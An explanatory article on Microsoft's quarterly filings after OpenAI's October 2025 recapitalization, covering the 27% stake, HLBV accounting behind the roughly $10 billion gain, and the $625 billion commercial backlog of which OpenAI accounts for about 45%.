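# Microsoft's quarterly report after OpenAI's recapitalization: the 27% stake, the $10 billion gain and the OpenAI backlog

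## The October 2025 deal and the documents Microsoft published in January 2026

Microsoft has funded OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, since 2019. On 28 October 2025 the two companies announced that OpenAI had reorganized its business as OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation (a company with shareholders that must also pursue a stated public mission), and that Microsoft now held about 27% of it. On 28 January 2026 Microsoft filed its report for October to December 2025, the first quarter to include the reorganization. Microsoft reported a gain of about $10 billion from OpenAI, and $625 billion of contracted business that it had yet to record as revenue.

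### From funding to a 27% stake

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019, it created a for-profit subsidiary to expand its research and products, and the nonprofit kept control, according to *Our structure*, a page on OpenAI's website. Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI began the same year. By the end of 2025, Microsoft had promised OpenAI $13 billion in total and had paid over $11.7 billion of it, according to Microsoft's January 2026 quarterly report, *Form 10-Q*.

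In the October 2025 recapitalization, investors exchanged their old claims on the for-profit business for shares in OpenAI Group PBC. All shareholders now own what OpenAI calls "the same type of traditional stock", which rises in value proportionally for everyone. The change also made it easier for OpenAI to raise money. Fortune (2025) reported that the deal lifted long-standing restrictions on its capital. Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the company had made several changes to the plan after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

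In the companies' joint announcement, Microsoft (2025) put its holding at roughly 27% "on an as-converted diluted basis" and valued it at approximately $135 billion. "As-converted" means that the calculation counts every claim that could be converted into ordinary shares as if it already had been. The total includes the stakes of employees, investors and the nonprofit.

The announcement also includes a second percentage, 32.5%, which still appears in articles about the stake. That was Microsoft's share on an as-converted basis, excluding OpenAI's recent funding rounds. The drop to 27% does not mean that Microsoft sold shares, because issuing shares to new investors reduces an existing holder's percentage even if the holder keeps all its shares. If Microsoft's holding stayed constant through those rounds, the new investors must have received about 17% of the enlarged company (27 divided by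 32.5 is about 0.83). The companies did not say which rounds were excluded.

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares, which OpenAI valued at about $130 billion. Current and former employees and other investors hold the remaining 47%. The valuations of the Foundation's and Microsoft's stakes each imply a value of about $500 billion for the whole company. OpenAI's shares are not traded on a stock exchange, and OpenAI refers only to the Group's "current valuation", so the $135 billion figure for Microsoft's stake is an estimate based on a private valuation. The notes to Microsoft's January accounts do not include this figure because the accounting method Microsoft uses for the stake does not follow market value.

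Microsoft thus owns slightly more of OpenAI Group PBC than the Foundation does, yet the Foundation controls it. Special voting rights let the Foundation appint every member of the Group's board and replace any of them at any time. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, the agreements with the two attorneys general also gave the nonprofit a veto over the release of new models. The Foundation also holds a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The stakes of 26%, 27% and 47% add up to 100% without the warrant, so if the Foundation receives those shares, Microsoft's percentage will shrink along with the other shareholders'.

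### The other terms of the agreement

Besides owning part of OpenAI, Microsoft sells it computing power, licenses its technology and shares revenue with it. The October agreement changed all of these arrangements, and the companies have since amended it. The terms described below were in force when Microsoft closed its books for the December quarter.

The largest sum in the October 2025 deal is OpenAI's commitment to buy "an incremental $250B" of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud-computing business, on top of what it had already promised to buy. Microsoft announced no period or yearly schedule for the purchases, and did not say what happens if OpenAI needs less. In the same item of the announcement, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal as OpenAI's supplier of computing, which had let Microsoft take on a new contract before OpenAI could give it to a competitor.

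Microsoft kept some of its exclusive cloud rights, although Fortune described them as having ended. Azure was to remain the only cloud for OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build its models into their own software, until the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is roughly an AI system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The agreement lets OpenAI serve US government national security customers through the API on any cloud, and OpenAI's other products may run anywhere.

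Microsoft may use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models that OpenAI develops after reaching AGI, subject to safety guardrails. Its rights to OpenAI's research, meaning the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models, last until 2030 or until an independent panel of experts verifies that OpenAI has reached AGI, whichever comes first. The October terms introduced this panel. OpenAI can still declare that it has reached AGI, but the experts must now confirm it. Microsoft has no rights to OpenAI's consumer hardware.

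The revenue share also lasts until the panel verifies AGI, but the payments are spread over a longer period than before. Microsoft did not publish the percentage in the announcement. In the 10-Q, Microsoft describes the revenue-sharing arrangements as "reciprocal", so each company pays the other.

OpenAI affects Microsoft's results in two ways. OpenAI's payments for Azure count toward Microsoft's revenue and operating income. Gains and losses on Microsoft's OpenAI shares appear below operating income, in "other income (expense), net".

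### Terms needed for the figures

An investor using the *equity method* records its share of another company's profits and losses in its own results and does not revalue its holding when the market price changes. Companies generally use the method when they have significant influence over another business but do not control it.

*GAAP* results follow generally accepted accounting principles, the US accounting rules. Microsoft also publishes *adjusted* results, which leave out gains and losses from its investments in OpenAI. The adjusted results still include Microsoft's sales to OpenAI, so they don't show how its business would look without OpenAI. In the press release for the quarter, Microsoft (2026) shows the same revenue, $81.3 billion, and the same operating income, $38.3 billion, on both bases, but different net income and earnings per share.

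*Commercial backlog* is a plainer name for Microsoft's "commercial remaining performance obligation", the revenue that business customers have contracted for but Microsoft has not yet recognized, whether or not it has sent an invoice. Most of it is for work Microsoft has not yet done, and it is not the same as cash in hand.

### Why people outside Microsoft read the filing

OpenAI was a private company and published no accounts. Outsiders had to judge its finances from press reports and what its executives chose to disclose. Microsoft is listed on Nasdaq and has to report every quarter, and its results include its gain or loss on OpenAI. Its accounts therefore offered an indirect view of OpenAI's finances, prepared under US accounting rules by a company that regulators and shareholders can sue over misstatements.

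Before the deal, Microsoft disclosed very little about its OpenAI investment. According to Constellation Research's *Microsoft owns 27% of OpenAI worth $135 billion*, Microsoft's latest annual report had combined $4.7 billion of costs from OpenAI with unrelated items in a line called "other, net", and had not given the investment's carrying amount (its value on the balance sheet). The firm noted that people were beginning to ask about Microsoft's losses on OpenAI. Microsoft published its next results a day after the October announcement, but they covered a quarter that had ended on 30 September, too early to include the new stake.

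The January report was much more informative. It disclosed Microsoft's percentage stake, the money Microsoft had paid in, and its net gain or loss from OpenAI for the quarter and for the same quarter a year earlier, when it lost $1.2 billion. But large gaps remained. Microsoft combined all its equity-method investments into one balance, with no separate carrying amount for OpenAI, and did not publish OpenAI's revenue, cash or debts. Microsoft says it may record such investments up to three months late when it cannot get sufficient financial information in time, though it books the effect of major events in the period when they happen. It does not say whether it records OpenAI's ordinary results late.

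### The four documents of 28 January 2026

Microsoft reported its results that day in a 10-Q, a press release, slides and an earnings call. These agree on the main numbers but differ in how thoroughly they were checked and in what they contain about OpenAI.

The 10-Q is the quarterly report that listed US companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator. It has the strongest standing of the four documents. The law requires the chief executive and the finance chief, here Satya Nadella and Amy Hood, to certify it personally. Deloitte & Touche, Microsoft's auditor, reviewed the accounts in it but did not audit them. In a review, accountants mainly look for figures that seem out of line and question the people responsible for the books. Deloitte describes this as "substantially less in scope than an audit" and gives no opinion on the accounts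 as a whole, stating only that it is not aware of any material changes they need. A full audit covers the whole fiscal year, which for Microsoft ends on 30 June. The December 2025 quarter was the second of fiscal year 2026.

The press release is the handiest source for a quick comparison of GAAP and adjusted results. It shows both, with the effect of OpenAI on a separate line between them. Microsoft also submitted the release to the SEC as an exhibit to a separate report signed by its chief accounting officer, Alice Jolla. The release includes the $625 billion backlog but not OpenAI's share of it.

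That share, about 45%, comes from the slides, as the trade publication Converge Digest reported, and from Hood's prepared remarks on the call. Jonathan Neilson, who runs investor relations, explained at the start of the call that the slides supplement those remarks and reconcile GAAP with adjusted figures. Deloitte's review covered neither the slides nor the call. Microsoft is still accountable for what it tells investors in them, but a reader who quotes the 45% is relying only on the company's word.

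The earnings call is the best place to look for reasons. In the transcript (Microsoft, 2026), Hood explains in a few plain sentences how the recapitalization changed the way the company records its share of OpenAI, which takes a dense paragraph in the 10-Q. Analysts could also press the executives on points the written documents don't cover, such as how durable OpenAI's commitments are. Much of what executives say on such a call is forecast, and Neilson warned listeners that actual results could differ materially. Hood gave earnings per share as $4.14 and said this figure was adjusted, while the income statement in the 10-Q shows $5.16 on a diluted basis, so news stories could correctly quote either number for the quarter.

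### Where OpenAI appears in the 10-Q

The 65-page 10-Q has no section devoted to OpenAI, and the relevant passages are scattered through it. Deloitte reviewed only the passages in the financial statements and their notes.

| Part of the 10-Q | What it contains on OpenAI | Covered by Deloitte's review |
|---|---|---|
| Note 1, accounting policies | The stake of about 27%, the accounting method, the $13 billion of funding commitments | Yes |
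| Note 3, other income and expense | Net gains and losses from investments in OpenAI | Yes |
| Note 10, income taxes | The gain as one reason why Microsoft's effective tax rate rose from 18% to 20% | Yes |
| Management's discussion | The history of the partnership, revenue sharing, rights to OpenAI's technology, the step from GAAP to adjusted results | No |
| Risk factors | Warnings to investors about what could harm the business, OpenAI among the subjects | No |

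Note 1 is best read first because its paragraph on OpenAI names the method behind the gain in Note 3. The $625 billion backlog is in Note 11, under the heading "Unearned revenue". Deloitte's review also covers Note 11, but the note does not mention OpenAI by name.

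## Reading the stake and the $10 billion gain

Microsoft calculates its gains and losses on the 27% stake using hypothetical liquidation at book value (HLBV), a variant of the equity method that it describes in Note 1 of the 10-Q.

### How the equity method and HLBV work

Under the ordinary equity method, an investor first records its stake at the price it paid. Each quarter, it adds its share of the company's profits to that amount or subtracts its share of the losses. If an investor owns 40% of a company that loses $10 million, it lowers both the carrying amount of its stake and its own pre-tax profit by $4 million.

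Unlike with a subsidiary, the investor does not add the company's revenue, costs and debts to its own. When voting rights alone do not determine who controls a business, US rules require an investor to consolidate it if the investor directs its most important activities and also bears a potentially significant part of its gains or losses. Microsoft concluded that it does not meet both conditions for any of its investments, so it does not include OpenAI's revenue and debts in its accounts.

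Multiplying by a fixed percentage works only if each owner would receive the same fraction of the company's assets as it holds of the shares. Microsoft says it uses HLBV because its rights and priorities in a liquidation differ from its ownership interest. Whether or not anyone expects a liquidation, Microsoft calculates what it would receive if OpenAI turned all its assets into cash at their book values, paid its debts and distributed the rest to its owners in the order their contracts require. Microsoft's gain or loss is the change in that amount since the previous quarter, adjusted for any money it has put in or taken out.

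HLBV can give a result far from a simple percentage. In an invented example, an investor owns 40% of a company and, in a liquidation, can take the first $60 million or 40% of the total, whichever is larger.

| Company's book net assets | Investor's payout | Investor's loss under HLBV | 40% of the company's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million at the start | $60 million | – | – |
| $70 million after a $30 million loss | $60 million | $0 | $12 million |
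| $40 million after another $30 million loss | $40 million | $20 million | $12 million |

The company lost the same amount in both periods, but the investor recorded nothing in one and two-thirds of the loss in the other.

Microsoft has not published its liquidation rights, so outsiders cannot repeat its calculation. The explanation in Note 1 is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that all shareholders now own the same type of stock. If every share carried an equal claim in a liquidation, Microsoft could calculate its share from the 27% figure alone. The term "as-converted" suggests that at least some owners hold securities convertible into ordinary shares, and such securities often give their holders a right to be repaid first. Microsoft does not say whether this is why the 27% figure is not enough.

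### Why a smaller percentage produced a gain

Microsoft recorded a dilution gain because its share of OpenAI fell in the recapitalization. The book values show how a smaller share could produce a gain.

Suppose an investor owns 40% of a company with $100 million of book net assets and carries the stake at $40 million. The company then sells new shares for $100 million, which doubles its net assets to $200 million and reduces the investor's stake to 30%. The investor's share of the net assets is now 30% of $200 million, or $60 million. It therefore records a $20 million gain, although it has sold no shares and received no cash.

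The gain arises because the newcomers paid more than book value for their shares. They supplied half of the enlarged company's net assets but received only a quarter of its shares, and the existing owners share the difference. If the newcomers had paid book value, they would have received half of the shares and the investor's stake would have fallen to 20%, and 20% of $200 million is the same $40 million as before. New investors in a successful technology company usually pay far more than book value, because the books leave out most of what its research, products and staff are worth.

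OpenAI's recapitalization was more complicated than a sale of shares because investors also exchanged their old claims for new ones. But it had a similar effect, leaving Microsoft with a smaller percentage of OpenAI and a larger claim on its book net assets. Microsoft does not publish OpenAI's net assets before and after the exchange, so readers cannot calculate the gain themselves.

### From $9,978 million to $1.02 a share

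The "$10.0 billion" in Note 3 is rounded. Later in the 10-Q, in its reconciliation of GAAP with adjusted results, Microsoft reports a net gain of $9,978 million before tax from its investments in OpenAI. Tax of $2,395 million leaves $7,583 million. Dividing that by 7,460 million diluted shares gives $1.02 a share.

| $ million, except per share | December 2025 quarter | December 2024 quarter | Change |
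|---|---|---|---|
| GAAP net income | 38,458 | 24,108 | +60% |
| Part due to OpenAI, after tax | 7,583 gain | 939 loss | |
| Adjusted net income | 30,875 | 25,047 | +23% |
| GAAP diluted earnings per share | 5.16 | 3.23 | +60% |
| Adjusted diluted earnings per share | 4.14 | 3.35 | +24% |

The growth rates differ so much because Microsoft's OpenAI stake produced a loss in one year and a gain in the next. That swing accounts for $8.5 billion, or 59%, of the $14.4 billion rise in GAAP net income. The adjusted growth rate of 23% is the better measure of how Microsoft's own business grew. The adjustment can also raise net income. In the fiscal year to June 2025, when OpenAI caused a loss, adjusted net income was $3.6 billion higher than GAAP net income.

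In its reconciliation tables, Microsoft puts the OpenAI gain in brackets because it is subtracting the gain from GAAP net income. Brackets usually mark a negative number, so readers could mistake the gain for a write-down of the stake.

The gain brought in no cash. The cash flow statement starts with net income and removes items that did not involve cash in the period. Microsoft subtracts $9,931 million of net gains on investments and derivatives, which combines the OpenAI gain with smaller items. It also adds back $4,446 million of deferred income tax, an expense it has recorded but not yet had to pay. It attributes some of the quarter's deferred tax to the dilution gain. After these and other adjustments, net cash from operations was $35.8 billion, up 60% from a year earlier. GAAP net income also rose 60%, but the match is a coincidence. Microsoft was still putting cash into OpenAI as an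 investor, and its total funding rose from $11.6 billion at the end of September to $11.7 billion at the end of December.

### $135 billion and $11.5 billion

In October 2025 Microsoft valued its stake at about $135 billion. Two months later the carrying amount of all its equity-method investments was $11.5 billion, up from $6.0 billion in June. That total includes investments other than OpenAI, so Microsoft carried the stake at no more than 8.5% of the October valuation.

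The carrying amount is much lower because it reflects what Microsoft invested, adjusted for the gains and losses it has recorded since. If OpenAI's valuation doubled, that by itself would not change the carrying amount. The carrying amount would rise if OpenAI then sold new shares at the higher price, because the sale would increase Microsoft's claim on OpenAI's net assets. The value of Microsoft's stake could fall by more than 90% before it reached the carrying amount and raised the question of a write-down.

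The $11.5 billion is slightly less than the $11.7 billion that Microsoft had paid into OpenAI alone, so even after the gain Microsoft carried the stake below its cost. This was because of earlier losses. Microsoft's annual report for the year to June 2026 shows net losses from OpenAI of $1.5 billion in fiscal 2024 and $4.8 billion in fiscal 2025, and Microsoft lost another $4.1 billion in the quarter before the gain. The losses over these nine quarters total $10.3 billion, so the December 2025 gain roughly cancelled them.

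### What the net figure leaves out

Microsoft describes the $10.0 billion as a net gain that "primarily" relates to dilution. It does not separately publish the dilution gain or the share of OpenAI's ordinary losses that it subtracted. If Microsoft also recorded a loss from OpenAI's operations that quarter, the dilution gain was larger than $10.0 billion. For example, if that loss equaled the previous quarter's $4.1 billion, the dilution gain would have been about $14 billion. This is only an illustration, because Microsoft's share of the losses may have changed with its rights in October.

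Microsoft may record OpenAI's ordinary results with a delay, so the reader also cannot tell which months of OpenAI's business the figure covers. Part of the figure may come from something other than the equity-method stake, because Microsoft refers to "investments in OpenAI" in the plural and says that the gains and losses on them come "primarily" from that stake.

### Estimating OpenAI's own losses

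In its 10-Q, Microsoft reported a net gain from OpenAI of $5,917 million before tax for the six months to December 2025. The gain for the December quarter alone was $9,978 million, so Microsoft must have had a loss of $4,061 million from July to September. The same subtraction after tax gives a loss of $3,086 million.

Commentators had tried to estimate OpenAI's whole loss as soon as the September figures came out. In its press release of 29 October, Microsoft (2025) reported net income of $27.7 billion under GAAP and $30.8 billion on an adjusted basis. The $3.1 billion difference was its after-tax loss from OpenAI. If that was 27% of OpenAI's loss, the whole loss was about $11.5 billion. Windows Central gave this figure in *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter*, which followed a report in The Register. The headline presents the loss as a fact, but the article says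 only that OpenAI "might have incurred" it.

The result depends heavily on which numbers one chooses. Besides 27%, the October announcement included 32.5%, Microsoft's share without OpenAI's recent funding rounds.

| Microsoft's loss, July to September 2025 | OpenAI's implied loss at 27% | OpenAI's implied loss at 32.5% |
|---|---|---|
| $3,086 million after tax | $11.4 billion | $9.5 billion |
| $4,061 million before tax | $15.0 billion | $12.5 billion |

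The pre-tax loss is the better starting point for estimating how much OpenAI lost, because the $975 million difference between the pre-tax and after-tax figures is a reduction in Microsoft's own tax. It is much harder to settle which percentage to use. The 27% dates from the recapitalization, which took place four weeks after the quarter ended and lowered Microsoft's share. The 32.5% may be closer to Microsoft's earlier share, but Microsoft has not said that the old agreements divided losses in that proportion.

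Under HLBV, dividing Microsoft's recorded share of OpenAI's loss by any fixed percentage would be an unreliable way to estimate OpenAI's total loss. In the example above, the investor with a 40% stake recorded a loss of $20 million in the second period. Dividing that by 40% gives a company loss of $50 million, but the company lost $30 million. The same calculation gives zero for the first period. HLBV may not yet have applied in September 2025. The passage that Windows Central quotes from Microsoft's report for that quarter mentions only a "share of OpenAI's income or loss", and Hood said on the January call that the method had changed with the recapitalization. Division may therefore be less misleading for that quarter than for later ones, but the percentage is still a guess.

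The method does not work from the December quarter onward. Dividing the $9,978 million gain by 27% would give OpenAI an absurd quarterly profit of $37 billion, because the gain came mainly from dilution. The September figure suggests only that OpenAI probably lost more than the loss of about $4.1 billion Microsoft recorded that quarter, since other investors presumably bore part of the losses too.

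### The stake from March to September 2026

The table tracks Microsoft's stake in OpenAI after the recapitalization. A dash means that Microsoft's press release for the September 2026 quarter did not include the figure.

| Quarter ended | Stake | Net gain or loss before tax | Net gain or loss after tax | Funding paid to date | All equity-method investments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | about 27% | $9,978 million gain | $7,583 million gain | $11.7 billion | $11.5 billion |
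| March 2026 | about 27% | $19 million loss | $14 million loss | $11.8 billion | $11.1 billion |
| June 2026 | about 25% | $632 million gain | $480 million gain | $11.9 billion | $12.0 billion |
| September 2026 | – | – | $207 million gain | – | – |

The after-tax loss for March and the pre-tax gain for June come from subtracting Microsoft's cumulative figures for the fiscal year.

In the 10-Q for the March quarter, Microsoft still put its stake at about 27% and reported a loss from OpenAI of only $19 million, against $768 million a year earlier. The small loss is weak evidence that OpenAI had nearly stopped losing money, because under HLBV a right to be repaid early can shield an investor from losses, as in the example above, and new money from other investors can offset them. Microsoft did not say whether either effect reduced its loss. The balance of all equity-method investments fell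 by $0.4 billion in the same quarter, far more than the loss from OpenAI could explain, so that balance is a poor guide to the value of the OpenAI stake.

By 30 June 2026 the stake had shrunk to about 25%. In the annual report, Microsoft attributes the year's decline to the recapitalization and "other funding activity", and refers to dilution gains in the plural. OpenAI's later fundraising therefore had a similar but smaller effect than the recapitalization. If Microsoft's own holding did not change, a fall from 27% to 25% means new shares made up about 7% of the enlarged company, though this figure could be off by several points because both percentages are rounded. Microsoft does not say how much of the June quarter's gain came from dilution. For the full fiscal year it reported a net gain from OpenAI of $6,530 million before tax and $4,963 million after tax, mainly from the recapitalization.

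In its press release for the June quarter, Microsoft (2026) removed the $480 million OpenAI gain from its adjusted net income but left in a $3.2 billion gain on its investment in Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. A reader who wants Microsoft's profit without gains on AI companies has to remove the Anthropic gain separately.

OpenAI added $207 million, or $0.03 a share, to Microsoft's net income in the September 2026 quarter, according to the company's *FY27 Q1* press release. That was less than 1% of the total, yet GAAP net income grew by 32% and adjusted net income by only 18%. Most of the gap arose because OpenAI had cost Microsoft $3,086 million after tax in the same quarter a year earlier. The effect will reverse in the December 2026 quarter, which will be compared with a quarter that included the $7,583 million gain. Unless OpenAI produces another gain of that size, GAAP net income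 will grow more slowly than adjusted net income, or even fall while adjusted net income rises.

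## Reading the $625 billion backlog and OpenAI's share of it

The $10 billion gain came from Microsoft's shares in OpenAI, while the backlog comes from what OpenAI and other customers have agreed to buy from Microsoft. Microsoft would therefore report a backlog even if it owned no part of OpenAI.

### What enters the backlog and what leaves it

Under US accounting rules, a signed contract counts toward the backlog only if it meets certain conditions, which the finance newsletter OnlyCFO described in an article on the software company Oracle. Both sides must have approved an enforceable contract with clear payment terms, and the seller must think it probable that the customer will pay. The seller may count only the amount that the customer cannot cancel without a significant penalty. An Azure customer that pays for what it uses each month, with no commitment to buy more, therefore adds nothing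 to the backlog.

Microsoft adds a contract's value to the backlog when the customer signs and removes it gradually as it delivers the service and recognizes the revenue. Invoicing only moves the invoiced amount into "unearned revenue", the part of the backlog that Microsoft has invoiced but not yet earned. For example, a customer might sign a three-year contract for $30 million, with Microsoft invoicing $10 million at the start of each year.

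| Date | Invoiced but not earned | Not yet invoiced | Backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the contract | $10 million | $20 million | $30 million |
| After six months | $5 million | $20 million | $25 million |
| Start of the second year | $10 million | $10 million | $20 million |

The backlog can also fall without producing any revenue, for instance if Microsoft agrees to reduce a customer's commitment.

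At the end of December 2025, Microsoft had $54.0 billion of unearned revenue, less than 9% of all its contracted future revenue. It had not yet invoiced the rest. Unearned revenue in the segment that includes Azure was $11.4 billion and had fallen since June, so OpenAI cannot have paid for much of its commitment in advance.

### The figures in Note 11

In Note 11 of the 10-Q, Microsoft reports total remaining performance obligations of $631 billion. Commercial customers account for $625 billion of that, the figure in the headlines. Microsoft expected to recognize about 25% of the commercial backlog, or roughly $156 billion, within 12 months and the other $469 billion later. The weighted average duration was about 2.5 years.

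In the same note for June 2025, Microsoft expected to recognize about 40% of a $375 billion total, or $150 billion, within 12 months. Six months later, the share had fallen to 25% of $631 billion, or $158 billion. The total had grown by $256 billion, but the amount due within a year had grown by only about $8 billion, so nearly all of the increase was revenue more than a year away.

Microsoft warns in Note 11 that estimating the backlog can involve significant judgment, including about variable consideration and "potential renegotiation of commitments". Variable consideration is the part of a price not fixed in advance, such as charges based on usage. The June 2025 note did not include this warning. Microsoft (2026) repeated the warning in the accounting policies of its annual report for the year to June 2026. The timing fits the arrival of a very large OpenAI contract, but Microsoft does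 not connect the warning to any customer.

Hood also said on the January call that the backlog "continues to be reported net of reserves", meaning that Microsoft has already made a deduction for amounts it may not recognize. The $625 billion may therefore be lower than the face value of the contracts. Hood did not say how large the reserves are or which contracts they cover.

### Where Microsoft published the 45%

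The 10-Q does not link OpenAI to the $625 billion backlog or give the company's 45% share, so someone who read only that report would not learn that one customer accounted for nearly half of the total.

Microsoft published OpenAI's share of its commercial remaining performance obligation (RPO) in two places, a slide and the earnings call, with slightly different wording. According to the trade publication Cloud Wars, the slide reads, "Roughly 45% of the commercial RPO balance is driven by commitments from OpenAI." On the call, Hood said, "Approximately 45% of our commercial RPO balance is from OpenAI."

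Neither sentence comes with a definition. For example, Microsoft did not say how much of its reserves it had deducted from OpenAI's part. Microsoft has no duty to update a number it chose to put on a slide, and it has not kept disclosing this one. Windows Central noted that Microsoft had not said how much OpenAI contributed in the previous quarter. On the next two calls, Hood gave the backlog's growth excluding OpenAI but not OpenAI's share. The 45% therefore applies to only one date, and applying it to a later backlog is a guess.

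### OpenAI's part in dollars

OpenAI's 45% share of the $625 billion backlog is about $281 billion. If Microsoft rounded to the nearest percentage point, the true amount lies between $278 billion and $284 billion. All other customers account for about $344 billion, the figure Fortune (2026) also gave.

Microsoft's growth rates allow an estimate of OpenAI's share of the backlog a year earlier. The whole backlog grew 110% from $298 billion, while the part without OpenAI grew 28%. If the 28% figure excludes OpenAI from both years, other customers accounted for about $269 billion in December 2024 and OpenAI for about $29 billion.

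| $ billion | December 2024 | December 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 29 | about 281 | +252 |
| All other customers | about 269 | about 344 | +75 |
| Commercial backlog | 298 | 625 | +327 |

The assumption is reasonable, because growth would have been only 15% if Microsoft had compared the $344 billion with the whole of the earlier backlog, including OpenAI. Microsoft rounded its percentages, so the $29 billion could be off by a few billion. On these figures, OpenAI accounted for about three-quarters of the year's increase in the backlog.

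The 28% growth includes Anthropic's commitment to buy Azure services, which Microsoft announced in November 2025, so it does not measure ordinary business growth either. Hood mentioned the commitment on the call but did not give its size. On a starting balance of $269 billion, every $10 billion from Anthropic adds nearly four percentage points of growth, so a commitment in the tens of billions would explain a large part of the 28%.

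### Why the backlog rose by less than the new commitments

The backlog stood at $392 billion in September 2025, according to Microsoft's *Investor Metrics*, a web page of unaudited figures. It rose by $233 billion in the following quarter. That increase is smaller than OpenAI's additional $250 billion commitment, even before counting commitments from Anthropic or other customers.

Part of the explanation is that Microsoft removes revenue from the backlog as it delivers services. Its June 2025 estimate that 40% of the commercial backlog would become revenue within 12 months implies an average of about $37 billion a quarter. Subtracting that from the previous backlog of $392 billion and adding OpenAI's $250 billion commitment gives $605 billion. The remaining $20 billion or so would have to cover Anthropic and every other customer that signed or renewed a contract.

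This seems too little. In the September quarter the backlog grew by $24 billion after a similar amount had left it, so customers must have added roughly $60 billion. Hood also reported healthy growth in the regular subscription business in the December quarter. Microsoft may have counted less than the full $250 billion, either because it deducted reserves or because part of the commitment did not qualify for inclusion. Some of the purchases might also have replaced older OpenAI commitments, although Microsoft called the $250 billion "incremental". Microsoft has not published a reconciliation that would settle this.

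The estimated $252 billion increase in OpenAI's part of the backlog over the year is weak evidence that Microsoft counted the commitment in full. OpenAI may have signed other Azure contracts earlier in 2025, and Microsoft was recognizing revenue from OpenAI throughout the year.

Hood also said commercial bookings, the value of contracts signed in a period, grew 230%, mainly because of OpenAI and Anthropic. That rate compares one quarter's new contracts with those of the same quarter a year earlier, so one very large contract can affect it far more than it affects the backlog.

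### The average duration and OpenAI's schedule

The 2.5 years is an average across all commercial customers, so OpenAI's contract could be longer or shorter. OpenAI's would have to average about 3.1 years if the other customers' contracts averaged two years, and about 3.7 years if they averaged one and a half. Microsoft (2025) gave an average of only two years on its October call, before the new commitment entered the backlog, which suggests that OpenAI's contract is longer than most. But Anthropic's commitment may also have raised the average.

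Even an average for OpenAI alone would not be enough to work out how much it buys each year. If the average measures the time until Microsoft recognizes the revenue, and is three years for OpenAI, then OpenAI could be buying equal amounts over six years, or buying little at first and steadily more until the contract ends after four and a half years.

The 25% due within 12 months is a somewhat better guide. If Microsoft expected to recognize 40% of the other customers' $344 billion in that time, as it did for its total in June 2025, those customers would account for about $138 billion of the $156 billion due. OpenAI would account for the other $19 billion, about 7% of its part. At a 35% rate for the other customers, OpenAI's figure would be about $36 billion, or 13%. The estimate is sensitive to the assumed rate, but in both cases Microsoft would recognize most of OpenAI's commitment after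 2026.

### The backlog through September 2026

Before the OpenAI commitment, the backlog had grown from $298 billion in December 2024 to $315 billion in March 2025, $368 billion in June and $392 billion in September. The table gives the later figures. A dash means Microsoft's press release for the September 2026 quarter did not include the figure.

| End of quarter | Commercial backlog | Growth in a year | Growth without OpenAI | OpenAI's share | Due within 12 months | Average duration |
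|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $625 billion | 110% | 28% | about 45% | about 25% | about 2.5 years |
| March 2026 | $627 billion | 99% | 26% | not given | about 25% | about 2.5 years |
| June 2026 | $678 billion | 84% | 25% | not given | about 30% | 2.3 years |
| September 2026 | $677 billion | 73% | – | – | – | – |

The backlog barely moved in the March quarter. On the April call, Microsoft (2026) reported that bookings fell 4% from a year earlier with OpenAI included but rose 7% without it. The backlog then grew by $51 billion in the June quarter. On the July call, Microsoft (2026) said all of that growth came from customers other than "frontier model companies", the developers of the most advanced AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

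OpenAI's share must therefore have changed, and the growth rates allow a rough estimate for June 2026. The estimate depends on OpenAI's part of the backlog in June 2025, which is missing. If it was still $29 billion, other customers accounted for $339 billion. With 25% growth, their part would reach $424 billion a year later, leaving $254 billion for OpenAI, a little over 37% of the total.

That is probably too low. In the June 2026 quarter, bookings grew 18% without OpenAI but only 10% with it. Including OpenAI could lower the growth rate only if OpenAI had also signed commitments in the same quarter of 2025 or had cut existing ones in 2026. If it did sign commitments in that 2025 quarter, its part of the June 2025 backlog may well have been above $29 billion, and each extra $10 billion raises the 2026 estimate by $12.5 billion. If OpenAI's part had instead stayed at its December level of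 $281 billion, its June 2026 share would have been 41%. A share of around 40% is a fair guess, but Microsoft has not confirmed it.

In the September 2026 quarter the backlog fell by $1 billion, although Microsoft reported that Azure revenue grew 48% from a year earlier. Even a flat backlog requires new contracts. Microsoft had expected to recognize about 30% of the June balance as revenue within a year, or roughly $50 billion a quarter, so it needed about that much in new commitments to keep the total level.

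The backlog's yearly growth rate is about to drop, whatever happens to sales, because the December 2026 figure will be the first compared with a year-earlier balance that also includes the $250 billion commitment. If the backlog stays at $677 billion, growth will fall from 73% to 8%.

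## Judging whether OpenAI's commitments will become revenue

Microsoft will earn OpenAI's part of the backlog, about $281 billion, only if OpenAI keeps buying and paying for years. On the day Microsoft published the figure, analysts questioned whether OpenAI could.

### The objection and Hood's reply

On the January call, Brent Thill, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, told Hood that "everyone's concerned about the exposure" to OpenAI. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft's stock declines after Azure cloud growth dips below 40%* (2026) reports that Thill also told CNBC people were asking whether OpenAI could meet its financial goals and pay Microsoft, Oracle and its other suppliers. The article also quotes Rebecca Wettemann of the research firm Valoir, who called the money due from OpenAI "mostly hypothetical at this point" and pointed to growing competition from Google and Anthropic.

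Concern that the backlog might depend on too few customers predates the 45% figure. Hood answered a question about it in October 2025, before OpenAI's $250 billion commitment entered the backlog. She said the backlog covered "numerous products" and "customers of all sizes", according to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*.

Microsoft's shares fell after the January results, by more than 5% in evening trading according to SiliconANGLE and by about 6% according to CRN's *Microsoft Q2 Earnings*. OpenAI was only one possible cause. Azure's growth had slipped from 40% to 39%, and Microsoft's gross margin was the narrowest in three years. Capital spending, mostly on data centers and their chips, was $37.5 billion, compared with the $34.3 billion analysts had expected. SiliconANGLE thought the cloud figures were the main reason. Keith Weiss of Morgan Stanley, who asked the first question on the earnings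 call, blamed capital spending and Azure and did not mention the backlog.

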